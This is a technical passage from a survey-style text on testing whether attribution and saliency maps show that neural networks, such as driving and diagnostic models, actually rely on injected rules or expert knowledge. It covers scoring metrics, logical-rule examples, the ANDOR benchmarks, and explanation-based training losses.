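The same goes for the settings in step 4. A colour image has three values per pixel, so each pixel gets three attributions, and Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them into one. They reported the best result for each method and score. That is reasonable on a benchmark where the right answer is known and the aim is to see how well each method can do. In a rule check, it would let a developer adjust the settings until the map highlighted the traffic light.

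The control model addresses the question of how to measure the impact of knowledge on a model's behaviour, which Wörmann and colleagues raise at the start of their survey. A saliency map of the trained model alone can at best show that the network uses the light, but the rule may not be the reason, since a network that merely imitates careful drivers may use the light too.

### Scoring the map

The simplest score is the share of the attribution that falls inside the region:

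µ = R_in / R_tot

R_in is the sum of the positive attributions inside the region, and R_tot is their sum over the whole image. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) uses the ratio R_in/R_tot to compare versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Arras and colleagues call essentially the same quantity "relevance mass accuracy".

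A large region collects a large share of any map, even one that spreads its attribution evenly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore also divide the share by the region's share of the image:

µ_w = µ / (S_in / S_tot)

Here S_in and S_tot are the areas, in pixels, of the region and the image. An even map gives a ratio of 1. The highest possible ratio increases as the object gets smaller, from 2 for an object that fills half the image to 250 for a traffic light that fills 0.4% of it. A few distant lights may therefore affect the average ratio over many scenes more than all the others.

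Both scores are sensitive to outliers. *Restricting the Flow* (2020), which compared attribution methods on photographs, found that the plain gradient method ranked best by share on one network because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum. Its preferred score counts pixels instead. For a region of n pixels, the score is the fraction of the n pixels with the highest attribution in the image that lie inside the region. Arras and colleagues call this "relevance rank accuracy".

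*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which checks only whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the right object. If it does, the map counts as a hit, and the score is the fraction of maps that are hits. The study allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, partly because one of the methods produced maps only seven pixels across on the shorter side. This margin makes the game much easier when objects are small. For example, it turns a traffic light of 30 by 61 pixels into a target of 60 by 91, about three times the area.

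A hit rate also needs a baseline. The same study calculated the hit rate from always pointing at the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs, this baseline was 69.5%, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly lower, 68.1%, with one of the three networks. On COCO, a collection of more crowded scenes, the baseline was only 27.7%. For a driving network, the equivalent baseline would be always pointing at the part of the image where traffic lights usually appear.

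Different scores can favour different methods. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution in video classification networks, compared its own method with an existing one, MambaLRP. MambaLRP placed the highest attribution inside the marked regions more often, while the new method placed a larger share of the positive attribution there. An engineer who computed both scores and reported only the better one would have two chances to pass the test.

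Researchers developed these scores to compare attribution methods. They assume that the network recognises a dog from the dog itself, and credit a method if its map falls on the dog. An engineer checking a rule instead has to assume that the method is accurate, and uses the map as evidence about the network. If the light receives little attribution, either the network ignores it or the method has failed to detect that the network uses it, and the score alone cannot show which.

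Kohlbrenner and colleagues at least checked their assumption by covering either the object or everything else in each photograph with the average colour and measuring how much the network's score for the correct class fell. It fell further when they covered the object, most clearly for small objects. Arras and colleagues still consider such scores unreliable on photographs, since classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have identified a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Their own pictures have a plain grey background that contains no information about the answer. Road scenes are much more like the photographs, because the layout of a junction, the brake lights of other cars and people waiting at the kerb all help to predict whether a driver will stop.

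This is why the procedure ends with a change to the input. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends a similar combination for image classifiers, pairing the pointing game, which measures agreement with human annotators, with an "alteration game", which measures whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier. Together they can reveal that a classifier has learned an effective method people would not have expected. The alteration needs care because a grey rectangle in place of a traffic light is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the rectangle itself. Repainting the lamp mostly avoids this problem.

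### An invented example

In this invented example, a camera image is 960 pixels wide and 480 high, and a traffic light fills 0.4% of it, or about 1,840 pixels. A network trained with a red-light rule outputs a plan to brake, and the light receives 12% of the positive attribution. The ratio is 12 / 0.4 = 30, so an average pixel of the light receives 30 times as much attribution as it would if attribution were spread evenly over the image. On its own, this ratio looks like strong evidence that the rule had an effect.

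The control model had the same training without the rule. In its map, the same light receives 9% of the attribution, a ratio of 22.5, so the injection accounts for only about 3 of the 12 percentage points. The control model learned from human drivers who stopped at red lights, so it plausibly learned to use the light too. Part of the 9% may also be unrelated to the network's decisions, because traffic lights are small, bright and high in contrast, and some attribution methods give such pixels high scores whatever the network has learned.

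Even the 3-point difference may be noise, because two networks that start training from different random weights will generally produce different maps. If three control models gave shares of 7%, 9% and 12%, one injected model at 12% would be unremarkable. An engineer should train several networks with the rule and several without it, then compare the difference between the groups with the variation inside each group. Dividing by area does not help, because the light is the same size for both models, so the ratios 30 and 22.5 have the same proportion as the shares 12% and 9%.

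The two scores can also rank objects differently. Suppose the car ahead fills 6% of the image and receives 30% of the attribution. Its ratio is 5, compared with 30 for the light, but its share is two and a half times the light's. If the attributions are faithful, the car contributes more to the braking than the light does. The ratio is useful for comparing lights of different sizes, but an engineer who wants to know what the network mainly relied on should compare the shares.

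### What the logic of the rule predicts

The prediction used so far, that attribution should fall on whatever the rule mentions, is too simple for a rule with more than one condition. For example, suppose a network exactly follows the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", and outputs 1 for stopping and 0 for driving on. If only the red light is present, the red light should receive all the attribution.

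If both are present, either one is sufficient, like the red light and the stationary car in the earlier Shapley example. Occlusion therefore gives each a score of 0, even though the network is following the rule perfectly. Their Shapley values are ½ each.

Now suppose that the network has learned the wrong rule and stops only if there is a red light *and* a pedestrian. With both present, it also stops. Here whichever appears first adds nothing and the other raises the output from 0 to 1. Each comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are again ½ and ½. The maps are identical, and the second network will drive through a red light at an empty crossing. To tell the two networks apart, the engineer has to include scenes with only one of the two conditions, or use a method that scores pairs of inputs. For two inputs, the pair score is

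I = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

where v is the output with only those inputs present. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "or" rule and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the "and" rule.

Rules that mention an absence cause a further difficulty. Take "go if the light is green and there is no pedestrian". Let g be 1 if the light is green and p be 1 if there is a pedestrian, so that a network that follows the rule computes

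f = g · (1 − p)

The scene has a green light and an empty crossing, so g = 1, p = 0 and f = 1. The method needs a baseline input to attribute this output. Suppose the baseline has no light and no pedestrian. Turning on the green light raises f from 0 to 1. The pedestrian input is 0 in both the baseline and the scene, so it can't receive any credit. The attributions to the light and pedestrian inputs are (1, 0).

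Suppose instead that the baseline has a pedestrian but no light. Turning on the green light alone leaves f at 0 because the pedestrian is still in the way. Removing the pedestrian alone leaves f at 0 because there is no green light. Only both changes together raise f to 1, so whichever comes second gets the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (½, ½). Integrated gradients gives the same result for this formula because g and 1 − p rise together from 0 to 1 along the path, and each contributes half of the total.

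A network that ignores pedestrians and goes whenever the light is green has f = g, so its attributions are (1, 0) under both baselines. The first baseline therefore gives the same map for this dangerous network as for the sound one, and only the second shows whether a network checks for pedestrians. A black image, the usual choice, contains no pedestrian and so behaves like the first baseline. The second would be an image with a person painted onto the crossing, and the map would credit the pedestrian's absence to the patch of empty road where that person had stood. Few engineers would expect a good map to highlight empty road, and someone who did not know the baseline would probably take it for an error.

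| Rule the network follows | Scene | Baseline input | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if red or pedestrian | red light only | neither | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Stop if red or pedestrian | both | neither | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Stop if red and pedestrian | both | neither | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Go if green and no pedestrian | green, empty crossing | no light, no pedestrian | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
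| Go if green and no pedestrian | green, empty crossing | no light, pedestrian | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Go if green | green, empty crossing | no light, pedestrian | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Each pair lists the light's score first and the pedestrian's second. Occlusion here means setting one input to its baseline value, which in the last two rows means adding a pedestrian. A real network has graded outputs, so its scores will not match exactly, but an engineer can still use these values in step 3 to decide which patterns would support the rule.

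### The ANDOR experiments

Schwenke and Atzmueller used a set of test problems they named ANDOR to check whether attribution methods find the inputs that a logical formula requires. In the simplest version, each example is a row of eight inputs, each −1 or 1. Two inputs lead to an AND gate, two to an OR gate and two to an XOR gate, which is true if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The last two inputs aren't connected to any gate. A final gate, which is AND, OR or XOR depending on the dataset, combines the three results into a single answer, true or false.

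The researchers generated all 256 possible rows of this kind. They did the same for a version with three inputs per gate (4,096 rows) and for one in which each input can take four values (65,536 rows). Combining these three versions with three possible final gates gives nine datasets.

The researchers knew which inputs each answer requires, which is an advantage over photographs. Showing that an AND gate is true requires all its inputs, but one negative input is enough to show that it is false. One positive input is enough to show that an OR gate is true, but showing that it is false requires all its inputs. Showing that an XOR gate is true also requires all its inputs, while showing that it is false requires two positive inputs or, if none are positive, all the inputs.

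Any input that the correct answer requires should score higher than every input that can't affect that answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller call the latter inputs the baseline, which is unrelated to the baseline input of an attribution method. Comparing scores with this baseline avoids having to decide what a score of zero means, which differs between methods.

The study covered 12 methods, including integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling), Grad-CAM and two of its variants, and four versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers applied them to small convolutional networks and small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained 33,600 networks, including the retrained ones described below, in 144 experiments. Their main results come from the 233 original networks that answered every held-out example correctly, because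 a network that makes mistakes may not have learned the formula.

Every method sometimes failed by ranking a necessary input below an irrelevant one. When the final gate was AND or OR, the methods did better on whichever answer was more common in the dataset, even though the researchers had balanced the two answers in training. If this carries over to driving, checks on braking would be less reliable, because cars spend most of their time not braking.

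In a second test, which gave the study its title, the researchers masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one, and trained new networks on what was left. These networks were right considerably more often than the remaining inputs logically determined the answer. They must have obtained the additional information from the pattern of the mask, so the order of the attribution scores contained information about the answer that was not in the high-scoring inputs. Guessing the more likely answer could account for most of the gap on average when the final gate was AND or OR, but not when it was XOR. In some cases, the same remaining inputs went with different answers, depending on which irrelevant inputs the mask had covered.

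XOR was the hardest gate throughout. On the simpler datasets, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, DeepLift, feature permutation and deconvolution rarely shifted information onto the irrelevant inputs. With a final XOR gate and four-valued inputs, all 12 methods consistently shifted information onto them.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) extended the study to 21 datasets, 14 methods and 404,880 networks. Some of the new datasets have only one type of gate, which allows a comparison by gate. The first column of figures below gives the percentage of examples in which at least one necessary input scored below an irrelevant one, averaged over the two answers. The other columns give each method's average rank among the 14 across all the tests in the study, where 1 is best.

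| Method | Necessary input ranked too low | AND only | OR only | XOR only | AND and OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.6% | 7.4 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| DeepLift | 32.2% | 5.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Relevance propagation, "rollout" version | 34.8% | 6.1 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Feature permutation | 35.1% | 7.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
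| KernelSHAP | 45.2% | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Relevance propagation, original version | 46.0% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Attention weights | 48.1% | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Even the best method ranked a necessary input too low in about a quarter of the examples, although the problems were tiny and the networks had solved them perfectly. No method was best for every gate. Many methods did worse when several inputs were jointly necessary, as in "go if green and no pedestrian", while Grad-CAM did worse when any one of several inputs would have been enough, as at a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing.

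These figures make the methods look better than they otherwise might, because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of treating negative scores for each method and kept the one that did best on the test in the first column. But the test may also be too strict. A network that answers every example correctly still outputs a real number, which can shift slightly when an irrelevant input changes. A faithful method would reflect this shift in the irrelevant input's score, and the test would count that as an error if a necessary input had a low score.

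The test also assumes that a necessary input should have a high score, which isn't true of every method, even in theory. In an XOR gate with both inputs positive and a baseline with neither positive, the first input to be added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0. Each input's Shapley value is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0, so even an exact calculation can't distinguish these necessary inputs from an input that has no effect on the output. Part of the failure on XOR therefore comes from giving each input a single score. Schwenke and Atzmueller draw a similar conclusion and recommend scores for pairs of inputs. They averaged the scores for each input value over many examples and used the averages to predict the networks' answers. Single scores gave the right prediction between 50% and 69% of the time, depending on the method, and scores arranged in pairs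 did so between 58% and 76% of the time.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to camera images. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that image recognition mostly involves AND and OR, since seeing a dog does not rule out a cat, and that XOR is an exception. If so, the last column of the table would be the most relevant, and integrated gradients and KernelSHAP would be reasonable choices, but they did not test this on images. Traffic rules with exceptions, such as "stop at red unless a police officer waves you on", combine AND with the absence of something, here an officer waving the car on, so testing them depends on the baseline input as described above.

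An engineer can easily apply part of the study's method to a driving check by marking some irrelevant regions in every scene, such as a billboard, a shop sign and a patch of sky, each about as large as the traffic light. If the light doesn't receive more attribution than each of these regions, the map is weak evidence that the network used the light, even if the light receives far more attribution than it would if attribution were spread evenly over the map.

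### Looking at the light and responding to it

Even if the saliency method is faithful and the traffic light receives most of the attribution, the network may still slow down at every light, whatever its colour.

Suppose that, in the invented example, an engineer repaints the lamp green and runs both networks again. The planned braking of the network with the rule falls from 3 m/s² to 0.2 m/s², while that of the control model falls only to 2.6 m/s². The control model slows down for traffic lights in general, whereas the network with the rule has learned to distinguish their colours. The maps gave hardly any sign of this large effect, since the light's share was 12% with the rule and 9% without it. Conversely, if the injection had merely made the network brake harder at every light, the light's share might have risen from 9% to 30%, and the network would still have passed the check.

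The two networks differ in their trajectories, but both use the light in both scenes, so maps of the green-light scenes alone are not enough to distinguish them. A sound network drives on because the light is green, so a map that explains its planned speed should highlight the light too.

An engineer could make the map sensitive to colour by using the green version of the scene as the baseline input. Integrated gradients would then place all the attribution on the lamp. The attribution would total 2.8 m/s² for the network with the rule and 0.4 m/s² for the control model, which are the differences between each network's outputs for the two scenes. These totals distinguish the networks and contain all the useful information, but the engineer can get them without a map by running each network on both scenes and subtracting. The map is more useful earlier, when the engineer doesn't yet know whether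 to repaint the lamp, remove the car ahead or erase the stop line.

Scoring can also discard the direction of an effect. If a red light makes a network accelerate, the light lowers its planned braking and should receive a negative attribution. Kohlbrenner and colleagues count only positive attributions, so this light would not count toward the score. Other researchers use absolute values, which worked best for integrated gradients in the ANDOR experiments. With absolute values, a light that makes the car speed up scores as highly as one that makes it slow down by the same amount.

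None of the scores measures whether the network's answer is right. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* states that the pointing game does not take classification accuracy into account. The researchers specify which object the method should look for, and a map can score a hit on an image that the network misclassifies. Kohlbrenner and colleagues likewise computed their maps for the correct class, whatever the network had predicted. Keeping the network's mistakes out is sensible when comparing methods, but an engineer checking a rule is looking for those mistakes.

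A better method would not solve the problem, because a saliency map does not distinguish between properties that occupy the same pixels. The simple questions that Arras and colleagues use concern the colour, shape, size or material of one object, and the correct region is the same for all four. If a network used a sphere's colour to answer a question about its material, its map could still fall entirely on the sphere. A traffic light also has several properties in one place: whether it is on, its colour, whether it is an arrow and which way the arrow points. A network that treats a green left arrow as permission to drive straight on would still produce a map that highlights the lamp. To find the error, an engineer would have to replace the arrow with a full green light and see whether the planned trajectory changes.

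## Do explanations change when knowledge has been injected?

In published comparisons, networks given a rule or expert knowledge in training usually produce explanations closer to that knowledge than control models do. How strongly this suggests that a network relies on the knowledge depends on how the developers injected it. If they trained the network to produce the expected explanation, finding that explanation afterwards is much weaker evidence than it seems.

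### A clinical protocol for diabetes

*Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) compared two small networks that predict whether a patient will develop diabetes within five years. The data were the medical records of 768 women. The knowledge consisted of two rules based on public health guidelines. The first predicts diabetes for a patient with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and blood glucose of at least 126 mg/dL. The second predicts good health for a patient with a BMI of at most 25 and blood glucose of at most 100 mg/dL. The rules make no prediction for anyone else.

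One network learned from the records alone. The other network's loss gave extra weight to every patient whose outcome a rule predicted correctly. In the main comparison, these patients counted 2.5 times as much as the rest.

To obtain explanations, the researchers fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions and read the tree as a list of if-then rules. They then compared the tree's rule for each patient with the protocol's rule. They split every feature at each threshold that appears in any of the rules and marked an interval with 1 if the rule allows it and 0 if not. A feature that a rule doesn't mention gets 1 throughout. In this invented example, the thresholds are 25 and 30 for BMI and 100, 126 and 140 for glucose:

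| Rule that predicts diabetes | BMI intervals | Glucose intervals | Match with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol: BMI above 30 and glucose above 126 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 | – |
| Tree A: glucose above 140 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 4 of 7 |
| Tree B: BMI above 30 and glucose above 140 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 6 of 7 |

The extra weighting hardly changed overall accuracy (76.2% without it, 76.5% with it). But among the patients whom the protocol classified correctly, the share that the network also classified correctly rose from 90.3% to 96.5%. The rules extracted from the network with the extra weighting were also closer to the protocol on all four similarity measures, whether the tree had 2 rules or 12. This difference remained when the comparison included only patients whom the protocol and both networks had classified correctly.

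No term in the loss referred to the explanations, so the network wasn't trained to match the protocol's reasons. However, the decision tree depends only on the patients' data and the network's predictions, so, like the rule pressures of Ye and colleagues, it cannot distinguish two networks that make the same predictions in different ways. The extra weighting brought the predictions closer to the protocol, and the tree reflects this. The similarity score is therefore more a readable summary of compliance than separate evidence that the network relies on the protocol's reasons. The trees also only approximate the networks, with somewhat more than 85% agreement. To test reliance, the researchers could have lowered a patient's BMI from 31 to 29 and checked whether the prediction changed.

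### An expert knowledge graph

Researchers can also compare attributions directly with expert knowledge. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) does this for photographs of 1,092 historic facades in four architectural styles. Art historians supplied a knowledge graph that links 14 architectural elements to the styles they are typical of. For example, a horseshoe arch is typical of the Hispanic-Muslim style, and a rounded arch is typical of both Renaissance and Baroque.

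The knowledge enters the model through both its architecture and its training. The architecture detects the elements and adds up its confidence in each, and a small network predicts the style from the resulting 14 numbers alone. During training, a procedure called SHAP-Backprop computes SHAP values for these numbers and adjusts the loss when those values contradict the graph. According to the graph, a detected horseshoe arch should raise the score for Hispanic-Muslim and lower the scores for the other three styles.

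The explanation measure, SHAP GED, is an edit distance that reflects how many links must change to turn the graph of the model's attributions into the experts' graph. At best it fell from 0.93 to 0.55, and accuracy was 3.6% higher than that of MonuNet, an earlier network for the same photographs. MonuNet has a different architecture, so the accuracy gain doesn't isolate the effect of the experts' knowledge.

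The fall in SHAP GED is also hard to interpret, because SHAP-Backprop trains the model to reduce disagreement between SHAP values and the graph, which is what SHAP GED measures. The SHAP values explain only the second stage, so they cannot show whether the score for "horseshoe arch" responds to horseshoe arches. But the detector had learned from 4,583 labelled elements, which makes a reasoning shortcut less likely.

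### Losses that act on the explanation

SHAP-Backprop is one of several methods that train a network on its own explanations. Their loss generally has the form L_task + λ·L_expl, where the explanation loss L_expl measures how far the attributions are from what an expert specifies. Researchers have mostly used these methods to make a network ignore a misleading cue.

An early version comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 paper by Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez (the study of BDD-OIA labels with the same title is a different work). For each training example n, an expert marks the features that should not matter. A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The loss is

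L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂(Σ_k log ŷ_nk)/∂x_nd )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y_nk is 1 for the correct class and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. The second penalizes the squared gradient at every marked feature, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than require large gradients for relevant ones, because relevant features often have small gradients once the network is confident. They advise choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size, rather than by accuracy on validation data that contain the same misleading cue.

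Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with a score for a whole group of pixels. Their method is called contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), and its loss is

L = L_task + λ Σ_i Σ_S ‖β_S(x_i) − e_iS‖₁

Here β_S(x_i) is the score of the group S in image x_i, rescaled to between 0 and 1 for each class, and e_iS is the score that the expert specifies. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences.

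Contextual decomposition splits every activation in the network into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that comes from everything else. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) gives the rules for common layers. Suppose a coloured patch contributes 2 to a neuron, the rest of the image contributes −1, and the neuron has a constant bias of 0.6. The method divides the bias in proportion to the absolute sizes 2 and 1, so β = 2.4 and γ = −0.8. Many networks then replace negative activations with zero. The method applies this step to β alone, which leaves it at 2.4, and then subtracts β from the neuron's actual output of 1.6 to get γ, which stays at −0.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives the patch's score at the output. Training with this score needs only the usual forward and backward passes, whereas a gradient penalty requires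 the gradient of a gradient.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the term attribution prior for any training penalty on attributions. Their attribution method, expected gradients, removes the need to choose a baseline input for integrated gradients:

EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ]

E averages over baselines x′ drawn from the training data and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. During training, one random draw per example is enough because the errors average out over many steps.

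Their priors don't require an expert to say which features matter. One of them asks that related features matter about equally:

L_expl = Σ_ij W_ij (φ̄_i − φ̄_j)²

Here W_ij is the strength of the known relation between features i and j, and φ̄_i is the average size of feature i's attributions. Erion and colleagues used a network of gene interactions as W to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. The prior improved the predictions significantly. The improvement disappeared when they randomised the gene network, so it came from the biological content of the prior and not just the penalty.

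For images, they trained the network to give neighbouring pixels similar attributions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attribution maps became smoother and often seemed to follow the object more closely, but accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. On very noisy images, however, the network was more than twice as accurate as the baseline.

### The circularity problem

In the leukaemia study, the genes with the highest attributions also covered more known biological pathways in the network with the prior than in the one without it. Erion and colleagues call this result expected, because the prior spreads attribution over related genes. The pathway count therefore mostly confirms that training reduced the penalty. The improved predictions are better evidence, since the penalty did not directly reward them.

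This circularity affects every explanation loss. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues used two classes of 5-by-5-pixel images. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify every image correctly from either the corners or the top row. Without an explanation loss, it always used the corners. With a penalty on gradients at the corners, the large gradients moved to the top row.

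Both rules give the same answers on these images, so accuracy cannot show which one the network uses. The main evidence that the network switched rules was its gradients, but the loss had rewarded small gradients at the corners. When the researchers penalised both regions, accuracy fell to chance, which is some indirect evidence that the penalty stopped the network from using them. But this required such a strong penalty that, as they note, the accuracy figure may be misleading.

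An invented driving example shows how a network can satisfy a gradient penalty and still rely on the forbidden cue. Let c be 1 if the brake lights of the car ahead are on and 0 if they are off. Engineers want the network to respond to the traffic light instead, so they penalise the gradient with respect to c. Suppose that, with everything else in the scene fixed, the network computes this braking score:

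z = −5 + 50·max(0, c − 0.4) − 50·max(0, c − 0.6)

At c = 0 the score is −5, which corresponds to a braking probability of 0.7%. At c = 1 it is −5 + 30 − 20 = 5, or 99.3%. The brake lights alone determine whether the car brakes. But z is flat around c = 0 and c = 1 and changes only when c is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero at the two values that occur in the data. A gradient map would show no heat on the brake lights. Real brake lights vary in brightness, so some training images would fall in the range where z changes, but the penalty would act only on those images.

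An engineer would have no reason to doubt such a map, because it shows what everyone hoped to see. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) suggests how persuasive such explanations can be. Seventeen students watched a classifier learn from a teacher's corrections. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. When they saw explanations that converged on the correct pixels, 65% did.

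### Checking with a different method

One way to address the circularity problem is to compute the map with a method that was not used in training. In the brake-light example, integrated gradients would add up the slope from c = 0 to c = 1 and give the brake lights a score of 10.

Rieger and colleagues checked CDEP in this way on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the 19,372 benign images showed a coloured patch beside the lesion, and none of the 2,282 malignant ones did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer. The researchers located the patches automatically by colour and penalised any importance that contextual decomposition assigned to them. They then drew Grad-CAM maps, which they had not used in training, and the patches had less importance in these maps than in the ordinary network's. They compared the maps only on example images, without a score, and the effect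 was weaker for patches close to the colour of light skin.

The second method can also be wrong. Ross and colleagues joined four measurements of iris flowers to medical measurements of tumours so that both predicted the class. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements, so it had used them. Yet LIME marked only one feature as important, a tumour measurement, which would have led an engineer to conclude that the network ignored the flowers. One safeguard is to test the method on networks that are known to rely on particular information. *GridVQA-X* (2026) trains two such networks to answer questions about images, one that uses the relevant objects and their positions and another that exploits a planted statistical cue.

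### Checking on data where the cue has changed

Changing a cue and measuring the network's accuracy gives stronger evidence, and it doesn't require the map. If the network no longer depends on the cue, its accuracy should not change. When Ross and colleagues penalized their network for relying on the flower measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without those measurements.

They also ran this check on handwritten digits. In the training images, a grey square in one corner had a shade that identified the digit, and in the test images the shade was random. Test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. With a penalty on the squares, accuracy rose to 96%.

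Rieger and colleagues repeated the test and added another in which each digit has its own colour in the training images and the colours are inverted in the test images. The last row of this table gives the results for skin lesions without patches as AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.

| Test | No explanation loss | Gradient penalty | CDEP | Expected gradients |
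|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, grey squares with random shades | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Digits, colours inverted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% | 10.0% |
| Skin lesions without patches (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | – |

All three methods solved the problem of the grey squares, which occupy their own pixels. The coloured digits were much harder because colour and shape share pixels. CDEP partly overcame this by penalising the scores of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, but it still misclassified more than two-thirds of the digits. Expected gradients reached 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

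The comparison between methods is less reliable than the comparison with ordinary training. Erion and colleagues say that Rieger and colleagues re-implemented their method incorrectly, and that this explains the differences they observed, at least in speed. The gradient penalty needed so much memory on the skin images that Rieger and colleagues had to use small training batches and could try few settings, which may explain its low score.

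The skin test also reveals little about whether a network relies on patches. A network trained only on images without patches, which could not have learned the cue, reached an AUC of 0.88, only slightly better than the 0.87 from ordinary training on the same test. A network may treat a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion and still judge lesions without patches well. The dangerous case is a malignant lesion with a patch, which the original data do not contain. Pasting patches onto malignant images and measuring how far the predicted risk falls would test for this reliance.

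When nobody can alter the inputs convincingly, existing data may contain examples in which a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. *UNMASK* (2026) uses such examples to screen text classifiers. It compares how often the classifier gives the answer the cue suggests on these examples and on examples without the cue. For driving, an engineer could select frames in which the car ahead has its brake lights on but the human driver did not brake. If the network plans to brake more often in these frames than in frames without brake lights, it may be relying on the lights. The two sets of frames could also differ in other ways, such as the distance to the car ahead, so the result would justify a controlled test but could not replace one.

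### Does the training change the model or only the map?

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) combined these checks in one experiment. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the garment. They added one of three misleading cues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the garment's class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue agreed with the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images and was random in the main test.

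They compared two ways of using the same expert knowledge, a mask of the garment. The first was to train with an explanation loss on the gradient map. One such loss penalised attribution outside the garment, much as Ross and colleagues had done, and the other pulled the whole map towards the mask. The second was to use the mask to change the training images. One method added images that showed only the garment, and the other added images with the garment removed, for which the network should not be confident of any class.

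The explanation losses increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on garment-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the attribution maps less. The researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same randomised test images they used to report results, so the accuracy gains may be somewhat overstated.

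They measured reliance by subtracting each network's accuracy on images that contained only the cue from its accuracy on images that contained only the garment. Garment-only training again produced the most consistent improvement, mainly for the coloured squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. It helped less with the colour cast, which remains on the garment when the background is removed. The explanation losses were more competitive for the colour cast, though their gains were small and inconsistent.

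How much the maps improved also depended on the method that produced them. The improvement carried over from the plain gradient, which the training had used, to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which work by altering the image. Integrated gradients should therefore not count as an independent check on a network trained with gradient explanations, even though it would expose the brake-light network above.

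In one case, a combination of all four methods seemed to succeed on almost every measure. The cue was a square that matched the class in 95% of training images. Accuracy with random squares rose, the network relied more on the garment and less on the square, and the maps shifted to the garment. But the maps became less faithful, as measured by changing the highlighted regions and observing the output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had changed the maps more than the network's behaviour. A map from the original network could be quite faithful because it highlighted the square the network used. An explanation loss can therefore make the maps less reliable for an engineer who later uses them to look for the fault.

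These results come from artificial images and explanation losses based on the plain gradient, so contextual decomposition or expected gradients could still give better results. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), for example, planted misleading features in the training data and found that networks trained with reasons did best on clean test data at every sample size.

Written explanations can also change what a model relies on. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning to pick the odd one out among several objects. In training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the reward did not reveal which feature mattered. Some agents also had to predict an explanation that named one feature. In the test, each feature singled out a different object:

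| Feature | Chosen without explanations | Chosen when explanations named it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The figures are based on the agents' choices rather than the explanations they produced, so the circularity problem does not arise. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found the same pattern in agents that learned by imitating an expert.

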